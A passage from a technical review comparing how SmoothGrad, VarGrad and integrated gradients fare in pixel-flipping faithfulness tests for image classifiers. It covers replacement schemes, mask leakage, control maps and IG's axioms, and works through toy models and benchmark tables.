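The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.1, but it makes the slope in $x_1$ swing between −9 and 11. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.5 reduces the score by 0.3 to 0.7, while lowering $x_2$ by 0.5 reduces it by 1.5, so a good ranking puts $x_2$ first. Gradient saliency puts $x_1$ first at about 80% of positions. The next table shows how noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 affects the ranking, given enough noisy copies.

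| How the noisy gradients combine | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of signed gradients | 1 | 3 | $x_2$ |
| Mean of absolute gradients | 6.4 | 3 | $x_1$ |
| Mean of squared gradients | 51 | 9 | $x_1$ |
| Variance of signed gradients | 50 | 0 | $x_1$ |

Only the signed mean removes the ripple, because the positive and negative slopes cancel. Taking absolute values or squares removes the signs, so the slopes add up and those rows mostly measure the ripple.

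Taking the absolute value after averaging gives the gradient saliency of the smoothed model, but taking it before averaging gives the second row. Captum's Saliency method takes it before averaging by default when used in a noise tunnel. To get the smoothed model's gradient saliency, the user has to set `abs` to false and take absolute values at the end. The setting doesn't affect the squared form, but it changes VarGrad, because absolute values vary less than signed ones. For $x_1$, using absolute values reduces the variance from 50 to about 10.

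The signed mean also needs the most copies. With 50 copies, the typical error in the mean for $x_1$ is 1.0, as large as the true value, and the absolute value of the mean wrongly ranks $x_1$ first about 2% of the time. With five copies, the typical error is 3.2 and the ranking is wrong roughly a third of the time. The mean square is steadier, with a typical error of only 11% of its value at 50 copies, but it settles on the wrong ranking here.

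VarGrad measures something else again. On a linear model the gradient is the same for every copy, so its variance is zero for every pixel and VarGrad has no ranking to offer. On a smooth curved model with small noise, the variance is approximately

$$V_i \approx s^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

A pixel ranks highly if its gradient depends strongly on its own value or the values of other pixels. The ranking therefore measures curvature and interaction, and a pixel with a large but constant gradient scores zero.

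Adding noise does little to fix saturation, the problem IG was designed to solve. In the toy model from the first section, the output is flat above 1 and the input is 2. With a standard deviation of 0.4, which is 20% of the distance from the baseline, only 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the function slopes. SmoothGrad therefore gives the input an attribution of 0.006, while IG gives it 1.

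### Integrated gradients inside the tunnel

A linear model again shows what each rule does to IG. The derivation is original. Let the weights be $w_i$, keep the attribution baseline $x'$ fixed, and add noise with variance $s^2$ to the photograph. The attribution of pixel $i$ for one noisy copy is

$$IG_i(x + \varepsilon) = w_i\,(x_i + \varepsilon_i - x'_i)$$

The noise has mean zero, so with many copies the three rules give

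$$M_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i), \qquad Q_i = w_i^2\big((x_i - x'_i)^2 + s^2\big), \qquad V_i = w_i^2 s^2$$

The mean is ordinary IG. A pixel that equals the baseline still gets zero, so a plain noise tunnel does not fix baseline blindness. The variance does not depend on the distance from the baseline. Since $s^2$ is the same for every pixel, VarGrad around IG ranks pixels by $|w_i|$, exactly as gradient saliency does. The mean square gives the same ranking as absolute IG when there is no noise, and its ranking approaches that of gradient saliency as the noise grows.

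The three-pixel model from the previous section had weights −3, 1 and 0.5, pixel values 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and a test that replaced pixels with 0.5. IG from black put the first pixel last, although replacing it lowered the score most. With $s = 0.2$, the noise tunnel gives these results:

| Rule | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Order | Deletion sum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.9 |
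| Mean square | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2, 1, 3 | −0.45 |
| Variance | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1, 2, 3 | −1.55 |

If $s$ is above about 0.32, the mean square also flips pixel 1 first and reaches the best possible sum.

The gain has the same weakness as the gain from gradient saliency. When pixel 1 is white instead of black, the mean correctly ranks it last, but the mean square and the variance still rank it first, which worsens the sum from −5.1 to −1.55. In the four-pixel model, VarGrad changes signed IG's sum from −2.0, the best possible, to 2.0, which is worse than the average random order. On a linear model, wrapping IG in a variance tunnel means computing thousands of gradients to get a ranking that one gradient would have given.

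If each colour channel receives independent noise, the variance of a pixel's total attribution is $s^2$ times the sum of its squared channel weights. Ranking pixels by this variance is certain to match the ranking from a gradient map only if that map also combines the channels by their squares.

Averaging too few noisy copies can make IG worse. On a linear model, plain IG has no noise to remove, but a tunnel with $n$ copies adds a random error of typical size $|w_i|\,s/\sqrt{n}$ to the mean. For the black pixel above, this error is 0.08 with 50 copies and 0.27 with five, which is not far below pixel 3's true attribution of 0.4.

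In a nonlinear network, a black pixel's mean attribution can differ from zero because the noise $\varepsilon_i$ multiplies the average gradient along the path, which may also depend on $\varepsilon_i$. This effect is proportional to $s^2$ when the noise is small. Clipping noisy pixels at black has a larger effect, because it makes black pixels brighter by about $0.4s$ on average and so gives them some attribution. With $s = 0.2$, the first pixel would get −0.24, which still puts it last in a signed ranking.

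### Noise at the other end of the path

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy separates the choice of an attribution method's reference from the choice of its perturbation distribution. Random baselines change the reference, while a noise tunnel keeps it and adds a perturbation distribution around the photograph.

On a linear model, zero-mean noise has the same effect whether it is added to the input or the baseline. If the baseline is $x' + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the noise, the attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i - \eta_i)$, and its mean, mean square and variance have the same form as with a noisy input. The random baselines in Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark helped black pixels because their average was mid-grey instead of black. A noise tunnel around IG with a black baseline still compares every pixel with black, however many noisy copies it averages.

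In a real network, it also matters where the noise is added. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, noise added to the photograph is scaled to $\alpha\varepsilon$, and noise added to the baseline is scaled to $(1-\alpha)\eta$. A noise tunnel therefore varies the images most near the photograph, while a random baseline varies them most near the start. If the score has already levelled off near the photograph, the tunnel smooths the long flat stretch where small, erratic gradients accumulate, which might make the map less noisy even though the reference is unchanged.

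Attributions also add up to different totals with random baselines and with a noise tunnel. With random baselines, they add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of the baselines. With a noise tunnel, the mean attributions add up to the average score of the noisy copies minus the score of the fixed baseline. If the noise is strong enough to disrupt the classifier's predictions, this second total can be well below the change in score that the user wanted to explain.

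### SmoothGrad in pixel-flipping tests

In *Playing the Network Backward*, smoothing the gradient improves its pixel-flipping score far more than switching to IG does. The table gives scores over the first 20% of the image and for patches. The SmoothGrad results use the noise level that scored best on faithfulness on separate images.

| Network and images | Noise (share of range) | First 20%: gradient saliency | First 20%: SmoothGrad | First 20%: IG | Patches: gradient saliency | Patches: SmoothGrad | Patches: IG |
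|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10% | 5.91 | 5.19 | 5.82 | 5.027 | 4.489 | 4.952 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 10% | 10.96 | 9.24 | 11.89 | 6.470 | 5.768 | 6.438 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 20% | 8.08 | 7.02 | 7.93 | 6.033 | 5.029 | 5.712 |
| ViT-B/16, Pascal VOC | 15% | 3.17 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 2.316 | 1.907 | 2.279 |

Lower scores are better, and SmoothGrad has the lowest in every row. At the 20% cut-off, its confidence intervals do not overlap with those of the other two methods. On ResNet-50, its score is 0.72 lower than the plain gradient's, while IG's is 0.09 lower. The exact noise level matters little there, since 15% noise gives 5.17. The benefit is smaller at the start of the curve. On VGG-16, SmoothGrad scores 14.12 over the first 5%, against 14.47 for the plain gradient, and the two intervals overlap.

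On the ImageNet images, the best noise level was the highest one tested for ViT-B/16 and the lowest one tested for both convolutional networks, so levels outside the tested range might have worked better for all three models.

Smoothing also made the maps more stable. The largest change in the map under small random noise fell from 1.448 to 0.726 on ResNet-50, compared with 1.207 for IG. On ViT-B/16, the highest-ranked pixel was on the object in 71% of photographs for SmoothGrad, 51% for IG and 36% for the plain gradient. IG's one advantage was on VGG-16, where it put a slightly larger share of its attribution on the object than SmoothGrad (0.550 against 0.533).

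These results do not settle whether signed averaging is responsible. The paper describes SmoothGrad as an average over noisy gradient maps, and its plain gradient map already takes absolute values, so the description fits taking absolute values either before or after averaging. The results do show that a comparison could mislead if it applied a noise tunnel to gradients but not to IG. Gradients would have a large lead, and most of it would come from the noise.

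### The squared form and VarGrad

Muzellec and colleagues tested all three gradient rules on ResNet-50 with 1,280 ImageNet photographs. They scored each map by its insertion score minus its deletion score. They also tested their own remedy, FORGrad, which removes high frequencies from the gradient before the attribution method uses it. They chose each method's cut-off to maximise this score on a different set of images.

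| Method | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | With FORGrad | Seconds per 100 images, without FORGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| IG | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 |
| Squared form | 0.36 | 0.36 | 42.1 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41.5 |

IG beats the plain gradient here, and ordinary SmoothGrad only matches IG. The squared form and VarGrad do much better than either, for the same amount of computation. Squaring helps here, unlike in the ripple example, where it was a mistake.

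Sampling error is one possible reason. If a pixel's gradients swing widely around a small average, their signed mean over a few dozen noisy copies of the image is mostly error, while their mean square is already fairly accurate. The mean square would then rank pixels well if gradients fluctuate most where the image contains something the network responds to. Another possible reason is that discarding the sign does little harm in this test.

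The FORGrad results support the first explanation but don't rule out the second. Filtering raises SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37 but doesn't improve the squared form or VarGrad, as would be expected if squaring had already removed most of the damage from high frequencies. However, FORGrad's cut-off was tuned on the score itself. Filtering is also much faster. A filtered plain gradient takes 0.89 seconds per 100 images and scores 0.28, which is higher than unfiltered IG.

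The squared form and VarGrad also had by far the best stability scores, at 0.003 compared with 0.22 for SmoothGrad and 0.72 for IG (lower is better). These scores may be misleading, because squaring small numbers makes them smaller, which also shrinks the distance between two maps unless the measure corrects for scale.

### Where SmoothGrad loses to IG

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) introduced SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the model's output. The paper's comparison includes SmoothGrad and IG on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. The main test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. Other tests use ROAD, which replaces each removed pixel with an estimate from the surrounding pixels plus some noise.

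| Test | Better | ViT-B/16: SmoothGrad | ViT-B/16: IG | DeiT-III: SmoothGrad | DeiT-III: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked first, average colour | Higher | 40.2 | 54.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Insertion, average colour | Higher | 32.8 | 47.0 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| Lowest-ranked first, ROAD | Higher | 65.8 | 83.1 | 71.1 | 85.6 |
| Only the top 10% kept, ROAD | Higher | 14.3 | 51.0 | 13.5 | 49.6 |
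| Highest-ranked first, ROAD | Lower | 52.7 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 61.2 |

With the average colour as the replacement, IG does much better than SmoothGrad on ViT-B/16 and about as well on DeiT-III. With ROAD, IG does much better on both networks when the test measures which pixels are enough to keep the prediction. When the test instead removes the highest-ranked pixels, as *Playing the Network Backward* does, the two methods are close on ViT-B/16 and SmoothGrad is clearly better on DeiT-III.

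The signs of the attributions can explain some of IG's lead. Trędowicz and colleagues note that the curves of signed maps rise above the original probability when the test starts with the lowest-ranked pixels, because those pixels have the most negative attributions. *Playing the Network Backward* ranks pixels without signs, so IG had no such advantage there.

Another problem with the 10% test is that scores can depend on how the kept pixels are arranged. In two controls on a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, keeping a random scatter of 10% of the pixels preserved a probability of 51.6%, while keeping a box in the centre preserved 13.5%. ROAD can rebuild much of a photograph from evenly scattered pixels, but little from a single block. SmoothGrad's 14.3% is close to the box and IG's 51.0% is close to the scatter. The match is loose because the controls come from a different network, on which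 IG scored only 28.3%. Still, a noisy, scattered map can do well on this test for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, and smoothing would remove that advantage.

Trędowicz and colleagues did not test the plain gradient on the transformers, so their transformer results do not show what the noise added. They did test it with the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Small on a private set of retinal photographs of premature babies. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first gave scores of 62.8 for SmoothGrad, 61.4 for IG and 58.6 for the plain gradient, where higher is better. The order is the same as on ResNet-50 in *Playing the Network Backward*, but the confidence intervals overlap.

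None of these three studies applies a noise tunnel to IG. Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark would be a good place to try it, because gradient saliency and IG with a black reference have very different insertion scores there. If the linear model is a fair guide, a plain noise tunnel should not fix IG's reference problem, but VarGrad should move IG's ranking closer to that of gradient saliency. IG's insertion score on pets with ResNet-50 would then rise from 0.187 towards 0.396.

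## How far a pixel-flipping score measures faithfulness

Every comparison so far infers that a map is more faithful because the score fell faster. But the test measures the model's response to altered images, while the map is meant to explain its response to the original. The inference holds if the score falls because the model has lost evidence it was using, rather than because of some other effect of the alteration.

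A model small enough to check by hand shows the difference. It has two pixels with values from 0 to 1, and its score is

$$f(x) = x_1 - 20\max(0,\; 0.1 - x_2)$$

If the second pixel is never darker than 0.2 in any real image, the second term is zero for all real images, and the score is the value of the first pixel. For the image (1, 0.5), gradient saliency attributes 1 to the first pixel and 0 to the second. IG with a baseline of zero attributes 1 and 2, because its path starts in the region where $x_2$ is below 0.1 and the slope is 20.

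| Replacement value | Gradient saliency (pixel 1 first) | Sum | IG (pixel 2 first) | Sum | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, −2 | −2 | −1, −2 | −3 | IG |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.5 | Gradient saliency |

When the test replaces pixels with zero, IG scores higher because it credits the second pixel, which makes no difference to the model's output on any real image. That credit is correct, since the pixel accounts for two thirds of the difference in output between the image and a black one. It could be called faithful if the aim is to learn how the model behaves on every possible input, but not if the aim is to learn what the model uses in photographs.

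### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

Picard and colleagues used more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs in their main deletion experiment. Across their tests, they tried 11 ways of replacing deleted pixels. Five use a single colour: zero, the dataset's mean or median, the image's own mean, or a random colour. Two use noise, and two shuffle pixels, either across the image or within a small area. The last two scramble the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves.

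The deletion ranking changed with the scheme, while the insertion ranking on ResNet-50, based on 14,000 attribution maps, hardly changed. Picard and colleagues still concluded that insertion was the less reliable test after checking which images the scores came from.

They classified an altered image as out-of-distribution if the features the network computes just before its final layer were far from those of every training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

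The ranking of methods stays stable across replacement values largely because of the images the tests start from. The deletion curve is highest while the photograph is still nearly intact, so that part of the curve adds the most area. On insertion, a method does well if the first pixels it restores turn an image of pure replacement values into something the network recognises, whatever the replacement was. The ranking can therefore be stable even if the test doesn't measure what the network used in the photograph.

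This weakens the best evidence for gradient saliency, because its clear wins are more often on insertion tests. The 80% figure may not apply exactly to Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark, which uses different networks and datasets and a different class score, but their insertion test also starts from a blank canvas.

The stability also varies by network. On a vision transformer, with nine schemes and 6,000 maps, the insertion ranking depended more on the replacement than it had on ResNet-50.

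Picard and colleagues wanted a way to replace pixels that removes information without producing strange images, but no existing scheme did both. The schemes that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data. For most of the schemes they checked, ResNet-50 still predicted a class with high confidence when the whole image consisted of replacement values, so the end of a deletion curve cannot be treated as a neutral zero.

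### Scattered pixels and accidental attacks

An adversarial attack changes many pixels slightly, so that a classifier gets the image wrong but a person sees no difference. Pixel flipping can do something similar by accident. Suppose a score is linear in 50,176 pixels, and the drops in the score from replacing each pixel are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

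| Pixels replaced | Typical change in the score |
|---|---|
| All of them | $224\sigma$ |
| A random 10% | $71\sigma$ |
| The 10% with the largest drops | $8{,}800\sigma$ |

When the test replaces the whole image, most of the changes in the score cancel out. Replacing only the tenth of the pixels that lower the score most has almost 40 times the effect, because none of their changes cancel. No region of this image contains an object or any other concentrated evidence, so the effect comes entirely from choosing pixels that all lower the score when replaced.

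Neighbouring pixels in photographs are not independent, but a similar case appears in the 2020 review where the network's score fell fastest under IG's ranking and then stalled. After 10% of the pixels were removed from a photograph of a greater Swiss mountain dog, the network had lost most of its score for that class, yet the dog looked almost untouched. The review describes this as IG in effect constructing an adversarial example. The later stall fits this reading, because IG had ranked the pixels to which the network was most sensitive first but had not ranked the rest of the dog's pattern well. The test filled the gaps by inpainting, which estimates missing pixels from their surroundings, so a more natural replacement did not prevent the effect.

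Gradient saliency cannot benefit from this cancellation as signed IG can, because it does not show whether each pixel raises or lowers the score. It may still benefit because its highest-ranked pixels are scattered. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) compared several methods with a random pixel order on VGG-16. Early in the test, the random order lowered the score faster than Grad-CAM, whose highest-ranked pixels form solid patches because it enlarges a coarse map from a late layer of the network. The three methods that did best, including the plain gradient, all pick isolated pixels.

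To separate the effect of scattering from that of location, Wang and Wang took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and removed them in random order. This worked better than either Grad-CAM's own order or a random order over the whole image. The advantage over Grad-CAM was greatest when about half of the chosen pixels were gone, then shrank to nothing because both orders eventually remove the same pixels. Grad-CAM had found a region that mattered, but removing scattered pixels from that region did more damage than removing a solid piece of it.

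Gradient saliency and IG both produce scattered maps, so it is unclear which gains more from the scattering. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that gradient saliency's lead on VGG-16 disappeared when the test removed patches of 39 by 39 pixels. This would happen if the lead came from scattering, but averaging a map over patches also changes the ranking for other reasons.

Wang and Wang also object to using pixel flipping to test the gradient at all, because pixel flipping tests how well a method measures contributions, which the gradient was never meant to do. If gradient saliency still outscores integrated gradients, which was built to measure contributions, the score probably depends on something besides contributions.

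The score depends on the attack-like pixels, and an engineer checking a fragile network would want to find them. They are less useful for explaining why the network recognised the intact dog.

### The shape of the removed region

The pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test blanks out pixels on the object's side. A network retrained on these images can infer the class from the position of the blank, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly.

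They express this with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\,|\,M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\,|\,x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If every missing pixel has the same conspicuous colour, the image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information.

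The masks can leak a lot of information about the class. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from IG averaged over noisy copies of each image, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, which ROAD uses, is to make the gaps hard to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

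$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are missing too, the software solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise a perfect average. Suppose two adjacent pixels are missing where a dark area of 0.2 meets a bright area of 0.8. Before the noise, the equations give 0.37 on the dark side and 0.63 on the bright side. These values preserve a blurred version of the edge, so the method hides the removal partly by restoring some of the information.

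This changed the results considerably. Rong and colleagues applied a noise tunnel to IG with each of the three combination rules and retrained networks on the altered images. The ranks below are listed from best to worst.

| Rank | Fixed colour, highest-ranked removed first | Fixed colour, lowest-ranked removed first | Neighbour filling, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IG | IG, mean | IG, mean |
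| 2 | IG, variance | IG | IG |
| 3 | IG, mean square | IG, mean square | IG, mean square |
| 4 | IG, mean | IG, variance | IG, variance |

When the test filled removed pixels with a fixed colour, averaging IG over noisy copies was either the worst choice or the best, depending on whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. With neighbour filling, it was the best in both orders. Neighbour filling also raised the rank correlation between the two orders, across all eight methods in the study, from −0.01 to 0.61. It made retraining less important too. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings of the methods with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

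Leakage explains less about ordinary pixel flipping, where nobody retrains the network. The equation describes what the best possible classifier could learn from the altered images, but a network trained only on intact photographs was not trained to use information in the masks. Even so, neighbour filling raised the agreement between the two orders from 0.01 to 0.58 without retraining. Much of that gain may come from neighbour filling making the altered images less unnatural.

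### Maps that should score badly

Another way to check a test is to give it a map that cannot be a good explanation. Kavak and Wachinger included Deconvolution for this purpose. They compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a randomly chosen wrong class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical maps. Deconvolution scored 0.9999, so its maps contain almost no information about why the network chose one class over another.

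Deconvolution's mean deletion score is nevertheless 0.158, against 0.280 for gradient saliency and 0.264 for IG (lower is better). Comparing these means is misleading because Deconvolution ran only on ResNet-50, where all methods have low deletion scores, while the other two means include the transformer. The next table averages the three ResNet-50 settings for every method and adds Guided Backprop, a relative of Deconvolution that, unlike it, also blocks the signal wherever a unit was inactive for the image.

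| Map | Similarity between classes | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.000 | 0.158 | 0.117 | −0.041 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.980 | 0.171 | 0.154 | −0.016 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.525 | 0.147 | 0.260 | 0.112 |
| IG from black | 0.569 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.000 |

On the same network, Deconvolution scores slightly worse than both IG and gradient saliency on deletion overall, but slightly better on pets (0.193, against 0.194 for IG and 0.197 for gradient saliency). On insertion, Guided Backprop beats IG on average, mainly because of the flowers results. Gradient saliency is well ahead of both controls on insertion, so its lead there cannot come merely from outlining objects as they do.

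IG's map can average a difference of zero without being random, although a random ranking would also average zero. As in the linear model, a signed ranking does no better than its reverse when the sign of a pixel's attribution does not predict whether replacing that pixel lowers the score.

A map that ignores the class can score fairly well because the test tracks the probability of only one class. Removing the outline of a dog lowers the probability of the correct breed, but it would probably lower the probability of any other breed too. In a photograph with a single object, the same pixels may matter for many classes, so similar maps for different classes don't prove that a method has failed. A stricter test would also track a second class and check that removing the pixels ranked highest in the first class's map lowers the first class's probability more.

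Kavak and Wachinger recommend using several kinds of measure together, including class sensitivity and overlap with the object. The controls do fail on Faithfulness Correlation, where both score almost exactly zero. But gradient saliency averages only 0.008 on ResNet-50, against 0.025 for IG. An unsigned map is at a disadvantage on this measure because it can hardly predict whether the output will rise or fall.

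#### A random map

*Hidden Monotonicity* includes a random map, and whether it beats IG depends on the test. IG has lost its signs in these results.

| Network | Test | Better | Random map | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Selectivity | Lower | 3.570 | 4.838 |
| VGG-16 | Pixel flipping, first 20% | Higher | 1.585 | 1.851 |
| ResNet-18 | Selectivity | Lower | 4.071 | 5.265 |
| ResNet-18 | Pixel flipping, first 20% | Higher | 1.067 | 1.226 |

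On both networks, IG beats the random map on pixel flipping but clearly loses to it on Selectivity. Either IG is worse than chance at ranking larger regions, or Selectivity measures something other than ranking quality. The random map also beats occlusion on both tests and both networks, even though occlusion directly measures the effect of removing parts of the image. Occlusion produces coarse maps, so this result fits Wang and Wang's finding that scattered holes do more damage.

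*Playing the Network Backward* also used Selectivity, and IG beat gradient saliency there by 0.03 on VGG-16. If a random map can beat unsigned IG by more than 1 on the same network and measure, a lead of 0.03 is very weak evidence that IG is more faithful. The two studies used different photographs and settings, so their scores are not comparable, but that lead would be easier to interpret if *Playing the Network Backward* had also scored a random map.

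### Subtracting deletion from insertion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed the symmetric relevance gain in 2024 to make results depend less on the replacement value. Picard and colleagues describe it as the insertion score minus the deletion score. If a replacement value raises or lowers both curves by the same amount for every ranking, the subtraction removes that effect. Blücher and colleagues found that the rankings of their six methods were more stable with the combined score.

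Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 replacement schemes on ResNet-50, and the ranking again changed with the scheme. They attribute the earlier stability to the use of replacements that removed little information. Excluding harsher replacements because they produce unnatural images would rule out zero and the dataset mean, which are among the most common choices in practice. It would also require a rule for deciding which replacements are mild enough to use.

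Subtraction cannot solve the problem in general. In a linear model, the deletion and insertion sums always add up to a fixed number, so for a given replacement the combined score ranks methods exactly as deletion does. In the three-pixel model with a black first pixel, replacing pixels with 0.5 gives gradient saliency a combined score of 4.75 and IG from zero a score of −0.15. Replacing them with black gives 0.5 and 3.1, which reverses the ranking. Subtraction helps only with effects that a linear model lacks, such as a general loss of confidence when an image looks strange.

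### Replacement images made for the model

Generative models can fill the gaps with realistic content, which should keep the images close to the training data. Picard and colleagues object that this content can restore the evidence the test has to remove. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map marks the snow, the test removes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The network's husky score barely changes, so the correct map looks wrong. In another of their examples, a random mask and a structured one led to reconstructions with the same content, and the two maps got the same deletion score.

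They propose an image that depends on the network but not on the photograph. The network's last layer computes the logits from a list of features, and an image whose features are all zero should carry no evidence for any class. To find one, they keep the strength $r$ of each wave in the Fourier transform at the average for the dataset and adjust only the phases $\varphi$, which set the positions of the waves:

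$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to its last layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The resulting image looks different for each network, which supports the idea that a plain grey square looks empty to people but still carries information for a network. This image removed more information than the usual replacements and stayed closer to the training data.

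This only partly solves the problem. When all features are zero, the logits equal the last layer's bias terms, so the classes are equally likely only if those terms are equal. The optimisation also controls only the fully replaced image, but nearly all of the score comes from images that mix the photograph with the replacement and have edges where the two meet. If IG used the same image as its attribution baseline, it would again gain from matching the test, as it did with Tan's maximum-entropy image.

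### Removing patches from the computation

Transformers process an image as a set of patches, and attention masking can stop them from using chosen patches, which removes part of the image without painting over it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares attention masking with three replacement values on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. It tests neither gradient saliency nor IG, but it includes a random order for every kind of removal. The table shows part of its deletion results, where lower scores are better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

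| Order of removal | Extremely dark | Extremely bright | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The extremely dark value lies outside the range of the test scans. With it, all the methods score about the same as a random order, presumably because a few such patches disrupt the network wherever they are. With attention masking, the gap between Grad-CAM and the random order grows from 0.008 to 0.176. The ranking of the best two methods also changes, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the gap to the random order is the more reliable result.

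Poolpol and colleagues also tested how much class information affects the score by averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. The deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for a random order. This test penalised a map without class information much more than deletion on ResNet-50 penalised Deconvolution. However, part of the change may come from how the maps handled sign, because the averaged maps used absolute gradients while the originals kept only positive evidence.

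These figures are limited evidence because the classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, and the paper gives two different attention-masking scores (0.412 and 0.445) for GMAR, one of its methods. Attention masking also removes whole patches and does not work on ResNet-50 or VGG-16. To use it for gradient saliency and IG, a researcher would have to sum each method's pixel values within each patch, and the sign of those values would again affect the result.

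### Tests with a known answer

A more direct check is to compare maps with the pixels that the model is known to use. Marking the object in a photograph does not identify those pixels, as Wang and Wang showed with a linear classifier of handwritten digits. They changed its weights so that the top left corner contributed the most to every class score. All the scores rose by the same amount, so the predictions did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The share of images in which the exact contributions pointed to the digit fell from 100% to 0, even though those contributions still explained the model correctly.

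Designed data has a related weakness: a trained network might not use the signal as intended. Katakam knew which four pixels carried the signal in each tiny image, but a network might rely on only some of them or pick up an accidental pattern elsewhere. A map that misses one of the four could then be more faithful than a map that includes them all. The right answer is certain only for a model with known weights, such as a linear model or a hand-built network, and such models are much simpler than the networks people want to explain.

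Even when the weights are known, the test must measure the same quantity as the map. In the altered digit classifier, removing the corner pixel lowers the logit more than removing any other pixel, so the exact map gets credit for ranking it first if the test measures the logit. But removing that pixel lowers the logits of all the other classes by the same amount, so every probability stays the same. If the test measured probability, the first step of a correct ranking would get no credit.

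## What the axioms guarantee and what they leave open

A pixel-flipping score depends on the images, the replacement value and when the test stops. An axiom holds for every network and every image, so no benchmark result can overturn it. Sarpong and Commey give this as one reason to compare attribution methods by their axioms. But IG's axioms give reason to expect better pixel-flipping scores only if they also constrain the order in which the test removes pixels.

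### The six axioms

Write $A_i(f)$ for the attribution that a method gives pixel $i$ when it explains the score $f$ at an image $x$ relative to a baseline $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed these axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | IG | Signed gradient | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | If $x$ and $x'$ differ in one pixel only and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, that pixel's attribution is not zero | Yes | No | No |
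| Sensitivity(b) | If $f$ does not depend on pixel $i$, then $A_i(f) = 0$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | $A_i(\alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha A_i(f) + \beta A_i(g)$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Completeness | $\sum_i A_i(f) = f(x) - f(x')$ | Yes | No | No |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping pixels $i$ and $j$ never changes $f$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i(f) = A_j(f)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

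Gradient saliency fails Sensitivity(a) on the toy model from the first section, where the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, although Sarpong and Commey mention raw saliency as a method that satisfies this axiom. It fails completeness even on a linear model. The score $3x$ rises by 6 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but its gradient is 3. Gradient saliency also fails linearity because it takes the absolute value of the gradient. Multiplying a score by −1 should reverse the sign of every attribution, but gradient saliency leaves them all unchanged.

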